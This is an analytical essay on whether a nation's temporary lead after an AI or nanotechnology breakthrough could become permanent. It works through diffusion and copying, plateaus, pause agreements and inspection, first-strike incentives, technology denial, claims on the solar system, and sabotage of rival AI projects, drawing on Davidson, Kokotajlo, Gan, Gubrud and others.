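Davidson expects technology to spread after an AI breakthrough mainly because AI companies would want to sell abroad. AI that can do research and management is worth more when it has workers, machines and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI shows German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines Germany already has. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. If the American government banned such sales, American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. The government would also struggle to stop other countries from obtaining a chip or robot and taking it apart.

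Kokotajlo, who had argued that even Israel might outgrow the world, did not think this would save the laggards. He compared the German robots to the factories, mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies. Much of the new industry was in the colonies, but Europe still dominated. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling, but pointed out that the German government could tax what the robots produced.

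Kokotajlo objected mainly that copying would be too slow. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to take a product apart, understand it and change their own factories. By the time they had a copy, it would be obsolete. Some products might be too complex for people to understand at all. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. If AI can invent things 100 times faster, it should be able to copy them at least 100 times faster, since copiers start with more clues than inventors do.

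The Nelson-Phelps equation shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader's technology used to grow by 2% a year and now grows by 200%, and the lagging country used to close 5% of the technology gap each year.

| Who does the copying | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| People at their old speed | 41 | 22 months |
| People and weaker AI, 10 times faster | 5 | 10 months |
| AI as good as the leader's, 100 times faster | 1.4 | 2 months |

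If copying speeds up as much as invention, the gap stays at 1.4 and the lead shrinks from 17 years to two months, but if copying doesn't speed up at all, the gap grows to 41. Kokotajlo and Davidson came to agree that the main question was whether other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo estimated from his *AI 2027* scenario that a project six months behind might do research only about a hundredth as fast as the leader. Davidson accepted that in such a fast scenario, Germany might not be able to use Chinese AI to copy quickly enough. He still thought other countries might catch up once software progress slowed, but Kokotajlo thought the leader would have won by then.

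Kokotajlo also argued that a leader staffed by AI would leak less. A rival could no longer hire away or bribe its researchers, and a human spy couldn't join a team made up entirely of AI. Hacking would also become harder if the leader had better AI to defend itself. Davidson agreed that spying would become less effective, but he thought it accounted for only a small share of diffusion. Published results and products on sale seemed more important to him.

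A rival could also steal know-how faster from an AI workforce than from a human one. The knowledge needed to build an F-35 is spread among thousands of people, so a spy can get only a little at a time. If the leader's know-how were stored in an AI model, the leader would have fewer secrets to guard, but a rival that copied the model's files could get most of that know-how at once, provided it had enough computing power to run the model.

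The number of companies that control the leader's AI may affect how much of it the leader sells. A single company that used its AI to invent products would have good reason to stop customers from using the same AI to copy them. If several companies competed to sell AI, a German manufacturer could probably buy help with copying from one of them. Even a monopoly might sell that help if it earned money only from selling AI and left the inventing to other companies. If the leader's government wanted to prevent copying, it would then have to stop the sales itself.

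## What a plateau does to the gap

If the leader stops improving, the laggard's copies no longer go out of date soon after they are made, so every further step brings the laggard closer. How much this helps depends on what has stopped growing and for how long.

### Three reasons for growth to stop

The technology can reach a physical limit, after which nobody can improve it. Progress can also stall temporarily when the easy improvements run out and the next ones need something nobody has yet, such as better chips. And factories can run out of matter and energy while their design can still be improved. These need not happen together, so a state that has filled its territory with factories can still replace them with better ones, and a state with a design that can't be improved can still build more factories.

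AI seems very far from its physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from the minimum energy a conventional computer needs to erase one bit of information. Today's chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, and that minimum would allow about three million times as many. Even the computers Drexler hoped to build, with 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per joule, would be about 3,000 times less efficient than the limit.

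Forethought bases its estimate for software on a comparison with the brain. It supposes that training an AI system to the level of top human experts would take about 10<sup>29</sup> operations. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10<sup>24</sup>, so a hundred-thousandfold reduction should be possible. Data and algorithms better than the brain's might reduce the number by a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion. The middle of the combined range is a trillionfold improvement, but the ends differ by a factor of a million.

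AI software has recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a trillionfold improvement would take 25 years, but if research went 100 times faster, it would take three months. Faster progress widens the gap between the leader and the laggard, but it also brings the plateau sooner. If the plateau came after a trillionfold improvement, a leader three months ahead would reach it at about the time the laggard started.

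Progress may well stall long before it reaches any physical limit, and the stall may not last. If AI software stops improving, Davidson and colleagues expect better chips to restart its progress, because each new kind of chip leaves room for software designed for it.

### A ceiling on accelerating growth

In the earlier example of accelerating growth, the leader's technology level is 24/(24 − *t*) after *t* months, and the laggard's is 24/(27 − *t*). Now suppose neither side can go above 24.

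| Month | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 23 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 24 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 25 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 26 | 24 | 24 | 1 |

The leader reaches the plateau in month 23 with a four-to-one lead, and the laggard reaches it in month 26. The lead is greater than two to one for only four months.

A higher ceiling widens the gap but does not delay catching up. For a ceiling of *C*, the gap peaks at a ratio of 1 + *C*/8, so a ceiling of 240 gives a peak of 31 to one. The laggard still draws level three months after the leader reaches the ceiling, although it is behind by 11 to one just one month before catching up.

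This example assumes that the laggard learns nothing from the leader, and that the leader advances at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and then stops. Changing either assumption would change the timing.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a country that paused its AI research would stay ahead of a rival that did not. The laggard in Gan's model advances in two ways. It does research of its own, and it copies from the leader by closing a fixed share of the distance between them each month, as in the Nelson-Phelps equation. If *F* is the leader's level and *B* the laggard's, then

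d*B*/d*t* = *a* + δ(*F* − *B*)

Here *a* is the speed of the laggard's own research, and δ is the share of the distance that copying closes in a month. Let *D* be the distance *F* − *B*, which is a difference and not a ratio. When the leader halts, *D* shrinks at the laggard's full speed, *a* + δ*D*. Covering a small piece of the distance, d*D*, therefore takes a time of d*D*/(*a* + δ*D*). Adding up these times from the starting distance *D*<sub>0</sub> down to zero gives the total time to catch up:

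*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*D*<sub>0</sub>/*a*

The number *u* is the ratio of the laggard's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If *u* is 4, copying supplies four fifths of the laggard's progress at that moment.

A laggard that had been keeping pace six months behind needs more than six months to catch up once the leader plateaus, because copying closes a share of the remaining gap each month and so adds less as the gap shrinks. Suppose both sides had been advancing by one unit a month, with the laggard six units behind and getting 80% of its progress from copying. Its own research then adds 0.2 units a month, and copying closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month.

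| Months after the leader halts | Distance left | Laggard's speed | Share of progress from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1% |

The laggard covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months, but takes another six to cover the rest. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed because it has almost nothing left to copy. A laggard that copied nothing would have kept its original speed and caught up in six months. So, for a given lead, the more a laggard depends on copying, the longer a leader that has stopped advancing stays ahead.

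Gan's full model adds growing computing power and lets better AI speed up research. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would take 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed. In the fitted model, a laggard that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, which closes 10.6% of its distance to the leader each month. If the leader halts, the laggard catches up in 12 months.

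Gan took the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lead from judgments about the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, not from the model. Gan then calculated what share of the laggard's progress must come from copying for both figures to hold. Nobody has measured that share directly, and the estimate is sensitive to the lead. In the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up implies that copying supplies 94% of the laggard's progress if the lead is four months, but 58% if it is eight.

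The leader could extend the 12 months by making copying harder. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, while slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

### A leader that only slows down

A leader that slows down but keeps advancing still adds to the gap while the laggard works to close it. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap *D* changes by *v* − *a* − δ*D* each month and settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ. The laggard never catches up if *v* is at least as high as *a*, the speed of the laggard's own research. If *v* is lower than *a*, the laggard overtakes the leader, provided that both continue at these speeds for long enough.

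In the six-unit example, the leader can therefore slow to a fifth of its old speed without losing first place, but this would reduce its safety margin. At half its old speed, it would end up only 2.25 units ahead, and if it then had to halt, the laggard would catch up in just under seven months instead of twelve. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its old speed, the laggard would pass it after about 16 months.

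In Gan's full model, the laggard's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed for the same date and level of AI. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so the leader can stay ahead by devoting at least 0.86% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader devotes only 0.5%, the laggard overtakes it after about 20 months.

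By the same equation, a six-month stall leaves the laggard only 1.9 units behind. If the leader then returns to its old speed, the gap grows to 4.1 units after six months and 5.2 after a year, approaching the original six. The laggard has less to copy than before, so at first it cannot keep up. It gains permanently only if it uses the stall to strengthen its own research. Doubling that research would let it settle 4.5 units behind.

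### Why a long pause helps the laggard

If both countries agree to stop research, the distance between them stays fixed, but both may go on building data centres, so the laggard could later close the gap faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. A laggard that broke the agreement after two years would therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start. Copying would go no faster, but the last part of the catch-up depends mainly on the laggard's own research.

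In the simple formula, this lowers *u* from 4 to 2 after one year and to 1 after two, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2 and then 5.2. Gan's full model gives 12, 8.6 and 5.7 months. The figures hardly change if the leader needs 36 months at full speed to reach the most advanced AI instead of 18.

A laggard with more computing power would be even faster. The next table gives the speed of the laggard's own research as the share of the leader's computing power needed to reach that speed.

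| Laggard's own research, as a share of the leader's computing power | Progress from copying at the start | Months to catch up at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | none | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The laggard starts six months behind in every row. With equal computing power, it needs only 4.4 months to cover the same ground, because the leader had fewer chips when it did so. In the first row, Gan's main case, the rival is very weak, with only 1.7% of the leader's research computing. A country that could challenge the leader in manufacturing would probably have more, so 12 months looks like an overestimate.

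The shrinking catch-up time also limits how long two rivals can keep such an agreement. They have good reasons to want one. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by both sides, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27%. These numbers follow from assumptions about how dangerous AI would be, but any government that believed similar numbers would want a pause if it could trust its rival.

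Gan models trust as a game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes research gets 3.2, or 1 if the other finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, because a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out at 2.5. The less time the laggard needs to catch up, the more inspection it takes to reach 32%. Neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

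At Gan's assumed price, inspection is affordable only while the laggard would need at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the price would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If both sides also committed to the same safety research, the pause would be more valuable and, at the original price, would last until month 25.5. Gan chose the payoffs and prices for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The mechanism is more convincing. The leader's time to respond runs out while the distance between the two countries stays the same, so an observer who watched only that distance would miss the change.

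However, a leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. Suppose the laggard cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, while the leader waits for the agreed end. The laggard passes the leader after 12 months and then has nobody to copy. When the leader restarts, its research is eight times as fast as when it stopped, so it covers 18 months' worth of progress in 3.6 months and still finishes first. This result depends on the laggard's own research being so weak. It also wouldn't help a leader whose rival had attacked during the two years between overtaking it and the end of the pause.

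### A limit is different from a pause

A country that pauses by choice stops at a point where further progress is still possible, perhaps even easy. The laggard can reach that point the same way the leader did. In Gan's model, progress even gets easier for the laggard along the way, because its research speeds up as its AI improves. The leader can also watch the laggard approach and resume its own progress.

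A natural limit is harder for the laggard to reach. The leader slows down because the remaining problems are difficult, and the laggard faces the same problems when it reaches that point. But the leader can't speed up in response to the laggard's progress.

Suppose each side's research halves its remaining distance to the limit every six months. The leader is halfway to the limit in month 0, and the laggard follows the same path three months later.

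| Month | Leader's share of the limit | Laggard's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 75% | 65% | 1.16 |
| 12 | 88% | 82% | 1.06 |
| 24 | 97% | 96% | 1.01 |

The laggard stays three months behind because neither side ever quite reaches the plateau. But the gap between their technologies shrinks toward zero. After a year the leader's technology is only 6% better, which no longer matters for most purposes.

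The gap does more harm where the last few per cent matter. The laggard's shortfall from the limit is always 1.41 times the leader's. If the limit is a machine that never makes a mistake, the laggard's machines always make 41% more mistakes than the leader's. In a process with a million steps, like those a nanofactory would need, that difference could decide whether the product works.

Copying would help here, since the laggard could take over solutions that the leader had struggled to find. But copying alone would take a long time to close the gap completely. Suppose the laggard's own research produced nothing near the limit, and it closed 13.3% of the remaining distance each month by copying. The distance would halve about every five months, so a laggard that started six units behind would still be 1.2 units behind after a year and a quarter of a unit behind after two. Gan's 12 months is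 therefore probably too short for a laggard approaching a natural limit, even if it is too long for a well-equipped rival of a country that has paused.

### Equal knowledge, unequal holdings

Suppose A and B both end up with the best possible factory design, which lets factories double in number every month, but A gets it three months earlier. Once both have the design, A's eight-to-one advantage in factories stops growing, but it doesn't shrink as long as both sides have room to grow.

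Only a limit on matter and energy can close the gap, and it does so only if the two sides have equal amounts of both. If A's territory can support a billion tonnes of factory and B's only 250 million, A ends up four times as large, even if B started first.

Forethought therefore states the case for catching up too simply. In its example, the United States is far ahead in technology and produces 90% of world output. It eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. Other countries then catch up, and it loses its lead in output unless it has used that lead to take new resources. This is right about an advantage that comes from better technology. But once every country has the same technology, output depends on the resources each has, so a small country would still have a small share. If land were the only resource that mattered, the United States, with about 6% of the world's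 land, would fall from 90% of output to about 6%, well below its present share.

The height of the plateau may also depend on how the leader got there. Forethought notes that the whole world might reach a higher plateau if trade continued. A leader that cut off trade and raised its share of world output from 60% to 99% would have no more output if this left the final world total 40% lower.

In the comments on Forethought's article, Kokotajlo partly conceded Davidson's point that laggards could recover once software stalled. He agreed that trailing nations might catch up or almost catch up if industry then took many years to grow. They would be worse off relative to the leader than when they started, but "not completely obsolete". His earlier *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) had argued that a leader could win even if technology advanced without sudden jumps.

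The arithmetic supports him, mainly because industry that takes many years to grow must be doubling slowly. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the world economy now uses. If output rises in step with energy, that growth would take between 11 and 12 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take, and how large a lead a six-month head start would give over a rival of equal size.

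| Doubling time | Time to grow 3,000-fold | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | nearly 12 years | 1.4 |
| 4 months | nearly 4 years | 2.8 |
| 1 month | nearly 12 months | 64 |
| 1 week | nearly 12 weeks | 3,000 |

A six-month head start hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row the leader finishes growing before the laggard begins. Most estimates for early robot factories are closer to the first row.

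Kokotajlo thought AI would still be improving rapidly when industry began to grow rapidly, so he did not expect the slow case. He thought that by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader would already have more than half of the world's output useful for further growth and could cut the others off. To pass half in six months, the United States would need to double its useful output every 3.8 months or faster.

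A stall in software progress might also favour a different country. Davidson and colleagues expect a burst of software progress to be most likely in the United States, where most of the chips are. They think industrial growth would give more weight to countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. A country that was behind in AI could catch up when software progress stalled, then pull ahead because it had more factories or could add them faster.

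Unequal holdings can make knowledge unequal again, because the side that builds more machines learns more from building them. In the discussion of Forethought's article, Davidson suggested a formula for this. If the formula gave machines and AI research equal weight, a country with four times as many machines as a rival and the same amount of AI would improve its technology twice as fast. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows how a plateau in one technology can leave the larger side improving faster in another, until production reaches its own limits.

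### The danger on the way up

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud feared that the crisis would turn into large-scale war "well before another technological plateau was reached". He thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed.

A foreseeable plateau could add to the danger. In the example with a ceiling of 24, the leader's advantage peaks at four to one in month 23 and is gone by month 26. A government that understood this would know that it would never have so large an advantage again. Gubrud described the temptation to strike on both sides. An established power that saw a rival building up quickly might feel it had to strike first. A state with poorer technology or fewer resources might start its own build-up early and in secret, and then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it.

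He also did not expect the end of growth to bring peace. Once both sides had used up the matter and energy within their reach, each would keep rearranging and improving its forces and look for more resources in the oceans and in space. Even with equal technology and resources, he thought, the two forces would be so closely mixed at sea and in orbit that whichever side struck first would benefit.

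His argument is strongest for machines like the ones he described, which copy themselves within minutes, because nobody could negotiate that quickly. Robot factories that took a year to double would leave time for talks, and would also give the leader years, instead of hours, to watch its rival catch up.

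## Using a temporary lead to make it permanent

Most of the ways B could catch up take time and work only if A leaves B alone. While A is far ahead, it could disarm B, frighten B into giving up its factories, try to keep the technology from B for good, or take resources that nobody owns yet. If any of these succeeded, B would stay behind even if A's technology then stopped improving.

### Drexler's leading force

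In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that the first state to have assemblers could use them both to win a war and to control the defeated country. Self-copying machines guided by advanced AI could police the population and do its work, so the victor would hardly need its subjects' cooperation. Nuclear weapons are little use for governing because they can only destroy.

Drexler still wanted democracies to develop the technology, because other governments would carry on if they stopped, and a worldwide ban would be hard to verify. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book he wrote with two colleagues, describes a scenario in which voters in the industrial democracies turn against nanotechnology and their laws end open research, but governments set up secret programmes because they cannot trust one another. Drexler's alternative was a "leading force" of cooperating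 democracies that would get the technology first and use its lead to build defences before less careful groups developed it.

This plan depends on the winners' restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that if a superintelligent AI could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their own country. In an interview with KurzweilAI, *Revolution in a Box*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed preventing a monopoly on nanotechnology among its aims.

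The democracies might also fall out with each other. In another scenario in *Policy and Prospects*, Japan builds the first molecular manipulator, with Europe and then the United States close behind. They have been at peace for decades, but they develop the technology in secret and quarrel over trade. Their strategists keep finding ways a superior power could safely strike first, with or without killing anyone. Defences seem possible, but not soon enough to help. Military planners have to consider what the other powers could do, whatever those powers intend, and the scenario ends in the middle of an arms race.

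### Whether a leader would use its chance

Gubrud thought it unlikely that any state would ever have a large enough lead to disarm all its rivals, though he agreed that such a lead would make this possible, perhaps with few casualties. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he wrote that the winner of a race would have a few years at most to choose between imposing a world order that kept rivals down and facing rivals with the same technology. Meanwhile, rivals would be hurrying to catch up, and their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack until nanotechnology had become very refined. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and thought a democracy would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war even against a big country that had no nuclear weapons left.

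The claim that time is short is the weakest part of this argument. Factories that doubled every week could fill A's territory in under a year, so two years would be plenty. Gubrud's conclusion therefore depends mainly on deterrence and resolve.

Deterrence is hard to overcome because a defence has to be nearly perfect. If B can launch 1,000 warheads, a defence that stops 99% still lets ten through. To let through fewer than one on average, it has to stop more than 99.9%, and A can't rehearse a full-scale nuclear attack to find out whether it would. But self-copying factories could supply interceptors in enormous numbers. *Policy and Prospects* imagines a leader that builds military equipment at a thousandth of its opponent's cost, and considers even a leak-proof missile shield practical for it. Gubrud expected that a state with the technology could also dig shelters for its whole population,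 perhaps within days.

A leader could defeat B's deterrent by removing any one of the conditions it depends on. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale explains that deterrence works only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, their weapons survive the first attack, and the retaliation does harm that the attacker cares about. However, the preparations could reveal A's plans. Gubrud noted that building shelters on this scale would alarm potential rivals, who might then act before A had finished.

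The same essay counts political will as part of a decisive advantage, since an option that a government would never use doesn't give it one. By that standard, the same lead could be decisive for a ruthless dictatorship but not for a democracy. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. Gubrud's point about nerve therefore gives reason to expect restraint from some leaders, but B may not want its survival to depend on facing one of them.

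A can get its way by threats alone only if B knows what A can do. Some weapons work only as long as the enemy doesn't know about them, so A would have to choose between revealing such a weapon, which might allow B to counter it, and using it without warning. If A's advantage consisted mainly of secrets, it would therefore find it hard to coerce B peacefully.

### Why a short lead tempts its holder

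Phoenix and Mike Treder, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took the temptation to strike more seriously than Gubrud did. In a 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix wrote that many factors would tempt a state with a temporary advantage to attack first. New weapons would appear so quickly that no state could be sure what its enemy would have next.

GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) gives a further reason. Phoenix thought that nanofactories would help attackers much more than defenders, and that weapons and defences would change too quickly for anything like stable nuclear deterrence to develop. If A can't defend itself against B's future weapons, A's safest time to act is before B has a nanofactory. A might then destroy B's technological base, or force B to accept extremely intrusive surveillance.

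Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, added that self-sufficient countries would lose one of their reasons for keeping the peace. If each can make what it needs from local materials, it has little trade to lose in a war. A government would also find it almost impossible to know how many weapons its neighbour could soon have. Treder accepted that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but thought that it might also tempt them to strike before the technology spread. The timing seems to favour an early strike, because A can be fairly sure that B has no nanotechnology weapons only before B builds its first factory.

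Treder (2006) also wrote, in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, that if only one side had weapons from nanofactories, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor "in total command of the world". He recalled that Francisco Pizarro's 169 men routed an Inca army of 80,000 in a day in 1532. The comparison helps explain how numbers can fail against better technology, but the Incas couldn't have destroyed Spanish cities in return. The victory also didn't end Inca resistance, since the last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

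Phoenix thought a first strike would probably lead to world domination, with harsh measures to keep the technology from everyone else, or to a series of increasingly destructive wars, rather than to a stable peace. By 2014 he had reversed his earlier position and preferred open development by hobbyists and academics to a secret government project. He thought open development would be more gradual and less likely to give any country a lead large enough to tempt it to strike first. Drexler's leading force would need that kind of lead.

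### Keeping rivals from the technology

A could win without conquering anyone if it kept improving its own technology and stopped every rival from developing anything stronger. Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage this way, rather than as Bostrom's complete world domination. Governments already try a mild form of denial when they restrict exports of advanced chips, but export controls only slow a rival down. To make denial permanent, A would also have to prevent B from inventing the technology itself.

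That would become harder every year. In 2003, Phoenix thought a successful programme might cost billions of dollars and take several years, but that ten years later it might cost only $100 million, which many companies could afford. A's monopoly would probably be much shorter if there were more possible builders. If a single rival has a 2% chance each year of succeeding in secret, A has even odds of keeping its monopoly for about 34 years. With ten such rivals, it has even odds of keeping it for less than three and a half years.

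Inspections would also have to be frequent, because if a hidden nanofactory doubled every week, a visit twice a year might come far too late. Phoenix warned that once the weapons or the factories had spread, preventing guerrillas from using them would require inspecting every cubic millimetre or constantly watching entire populations. Robot industry would be easier to monitor because it needs mines, power stations and large plants. But a ban on it would have to distinguish an ordinary automated factory from a forbidden one, and B could move from one to the other in small steps.

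Denial would also give people without access to nanofactories strong reasons to steal or copy one, because nanofactories could make water filters, mosquito nets and computers very cheaply. Phoenix proposed a single international programme that would distribute the technology widely, with technical limits on what it could make. B would then get most of the benefits but could not use the technology to arm itself. As pimpale points out, such an agreement could itself give a decisive advantage to the leaders of all the participating countries jointly. But A has the most to give up by joining. Phoenix expected that a country with an established programme of its own would be less willing to support an international one, so he wanted planning to start early.

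### Claiming the solar system

A state could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns, without taking anything its rivals already have. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought estimates that output could rise about a billionfold if technology allowed a state to collect the rest and raw materials didn't run out first.

Davidson argues that a United States with 90% of world output could keep its share after its technology stopped improving and other countries caught up, if it claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead. The others would then have only a tenth of the resources, even with equal technology. Owning all the land on Earth would not change this, because that land receives only a tiny part of the sun's light.

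In this version, countries claim space resources in proportion to their share of world output at the time, and those claims then stay fixed. A country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether the race for space would instead give the leader a more than proportional share, so that a country with 60% of output could secure over 90% of the resources.

The formula for self-copying factories suggests when a temporary lead would become permanent. If A and B send equally good self-copying machines into unowned space, A starts three months earlier, and each side keeps whatever it reaches first, the ratio of A's machines to B's stays the same until nothing is left to take. A ends up with 54% of the resources if the machines double every year, 89% if they double every month, and 99.99% if they double every week. On its own territory, B could catch up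 by building after A had run out of room, but in unowned space A's machines also take the room B would need, so the gap remains when growth stops.

The argument assumes that the law either permits such claims or doesn't matter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, bars countries from making any part of outer space their national territory, whether by declaration or by use. The treaty also leaves every country free to use space, so A could surround the Sun with solar collectors and say that it was only using the sunlight, though that distinction would matter little to B if no sunlight were left. A could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. A claim to most of the solar system would still break an international norm, at least in spirit, although Forethought presents outgrowing the world as a route to dominance that breaks none.

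A also needs access to space that B lacks, for long enough to secure its claim. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings. At one doubling a week, A could put the whole solar system to use in about seven months. At one a year, it would need thirty years, and for most of that time it would have to defend enormous unused resources against rivals who had caught up in technology.

Finally, the rivals have to let it happen. Davidson recognises that other countries might foresee that a United States with nearly all the resources could dominate them, and try to stop it. He suggests that the United States might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. That promise would have to remain believable even once the United States was so powerful that nobody could enforce it. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but Gubrud thought it would be decisive. Gubrud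 expected competition for newly usable resources, at sea and in space, to be probably the most stubborn source of tension between the leading powers, serious enough to divide friendly democracies. He thought any attempt to seize an empire in space would provoke a war, and that the settlers might be its first targets. He wanted countries to agree how to divide these resources before anybody could reach them.

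Abundance could make an agreement easier. If the laggards got 1% of the solar system, they would have about ten million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, makes a similar argument about the whole contest. When AI allows enormous growth and strong defences, he writes, a share of the benefits becomes more attractive to a state than "risking everything for dominance". In 1986, by contrast, he emphasised reaching the breakthrough first. His newer argument is convincing about wealth, since no country could notice the lack of a second ten-million-fold increase. But a country with 1% of the resources might still feel unsafe beside a rival with 99%, so the argument depends heavily on the defences.

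### What B can do before the gap opens

B can act before A decides. If it already has nuclear weapons, it can build more, hide them better and develop new ways to get them past defences. Gubrud estimated that China or India could have tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade using ordinary technology. Against 10,000 warheads, a defence that stops 99.9% would still let ten through. But a decade is much longer than A's lead is likely to last, so B would have to begin well before A's breakthrough. Once both sides have nanofactories, there could be millions of warheads, which Gubrud thought would be far more terrifying than the Cold War and perhaps no more stable.

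B can also look for allies or try to damage A's factories. The table shows what B would need to cancel a three-month lead in numbers of factories, if all the countries involved are the same size and B's allies start when it does.

| Doubling time | Share of A's factories B would have to destroy | Laggards needed to match A together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16% | 2 |
| 6 months | 29% | 2 |
| 1 month | 88% | 8 |
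| 1 week | 99.99% | 8,192 |

Both methods work well against robot factories but hardly at all against fast nanofactories. Destroying half of A's factories sets it back by one doubling time, which could be a year or a week. A can also weaken an alliance by offering the technology to countries that leave it. Gubrud expected countries that could not develop the technology themselves to depend on those that could, and to give them loyalty in exchange for access.

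Sabotage would therefore have to come early, while A had only a few factories or was still doing the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a proposal of this kind by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, called "mutually assured AI malfunction". Each power would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, by covert sabotage or hacking if possible and by missile strikes if necessary. If the powers all believed these threats, none of them would start such a project.

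Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this might help for a while but wouldn't last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state do without the large data centres that make good targets. Better security could also rule out sabotage and hacking, leaving only missiles. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. A desktop nanofactory would be an even worse target for sabotage than a small data centre.

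Theft is less violent and may be more effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would keep out a powerful state's most determined efforts. A laggard that can steal the leader's AI has less need to attack the leader. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a leader faces a dilemma, because its rivals can keep pace if they can steal its work and may use force if they can't.

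### How the belief in a decisive lead can start a war

B would act on what it expected A to gain from its lead. If B believed that A's first factory would soon make A unbeatable, it might attack even if A did not plan to seek that advantage, or if the factory would actually need a year to copy itself.

Katzke and Futerman build their case on this point. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. Those beliefs are the usual reason for racing, but they also give a nuclear-armed laggard a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader finishes the project. The laggard might hope to keep the war limited. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that the leader will end its independence, and considers losing it as bad as nuclear war. If an attack would remove that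 danger, attacking looks worthwhile to the laggard as long as it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below 50%.

Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which a leader could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but such large data centres and so much power use would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they still had a good chance of winning, but then the leader would have no comfortable margin and no time to spend on safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. A game can show that people in that position naturally think of attacking, but it is weaker evidence that governments would attack, because the players don't risk their own cities.

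The argument applies best to a sudden breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect a gradual advantage to spread to other countries, or to become obvious early enough for rivals to interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even very advanced AI might not dominate a rival whose AI was only slightly behind. A leader whose robot factories doubled only once a year would have good reason to let its rival see how slowly they grew.

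Advocates of racing reply that holding back does not remove the danger, because a rival could gain the same advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". On this view, relying on an agreement with an authoritarian government would be naive. Advocates of racing also argue that safety research needs access to the most capable AI systems, so slowing down might not make AI much safer.

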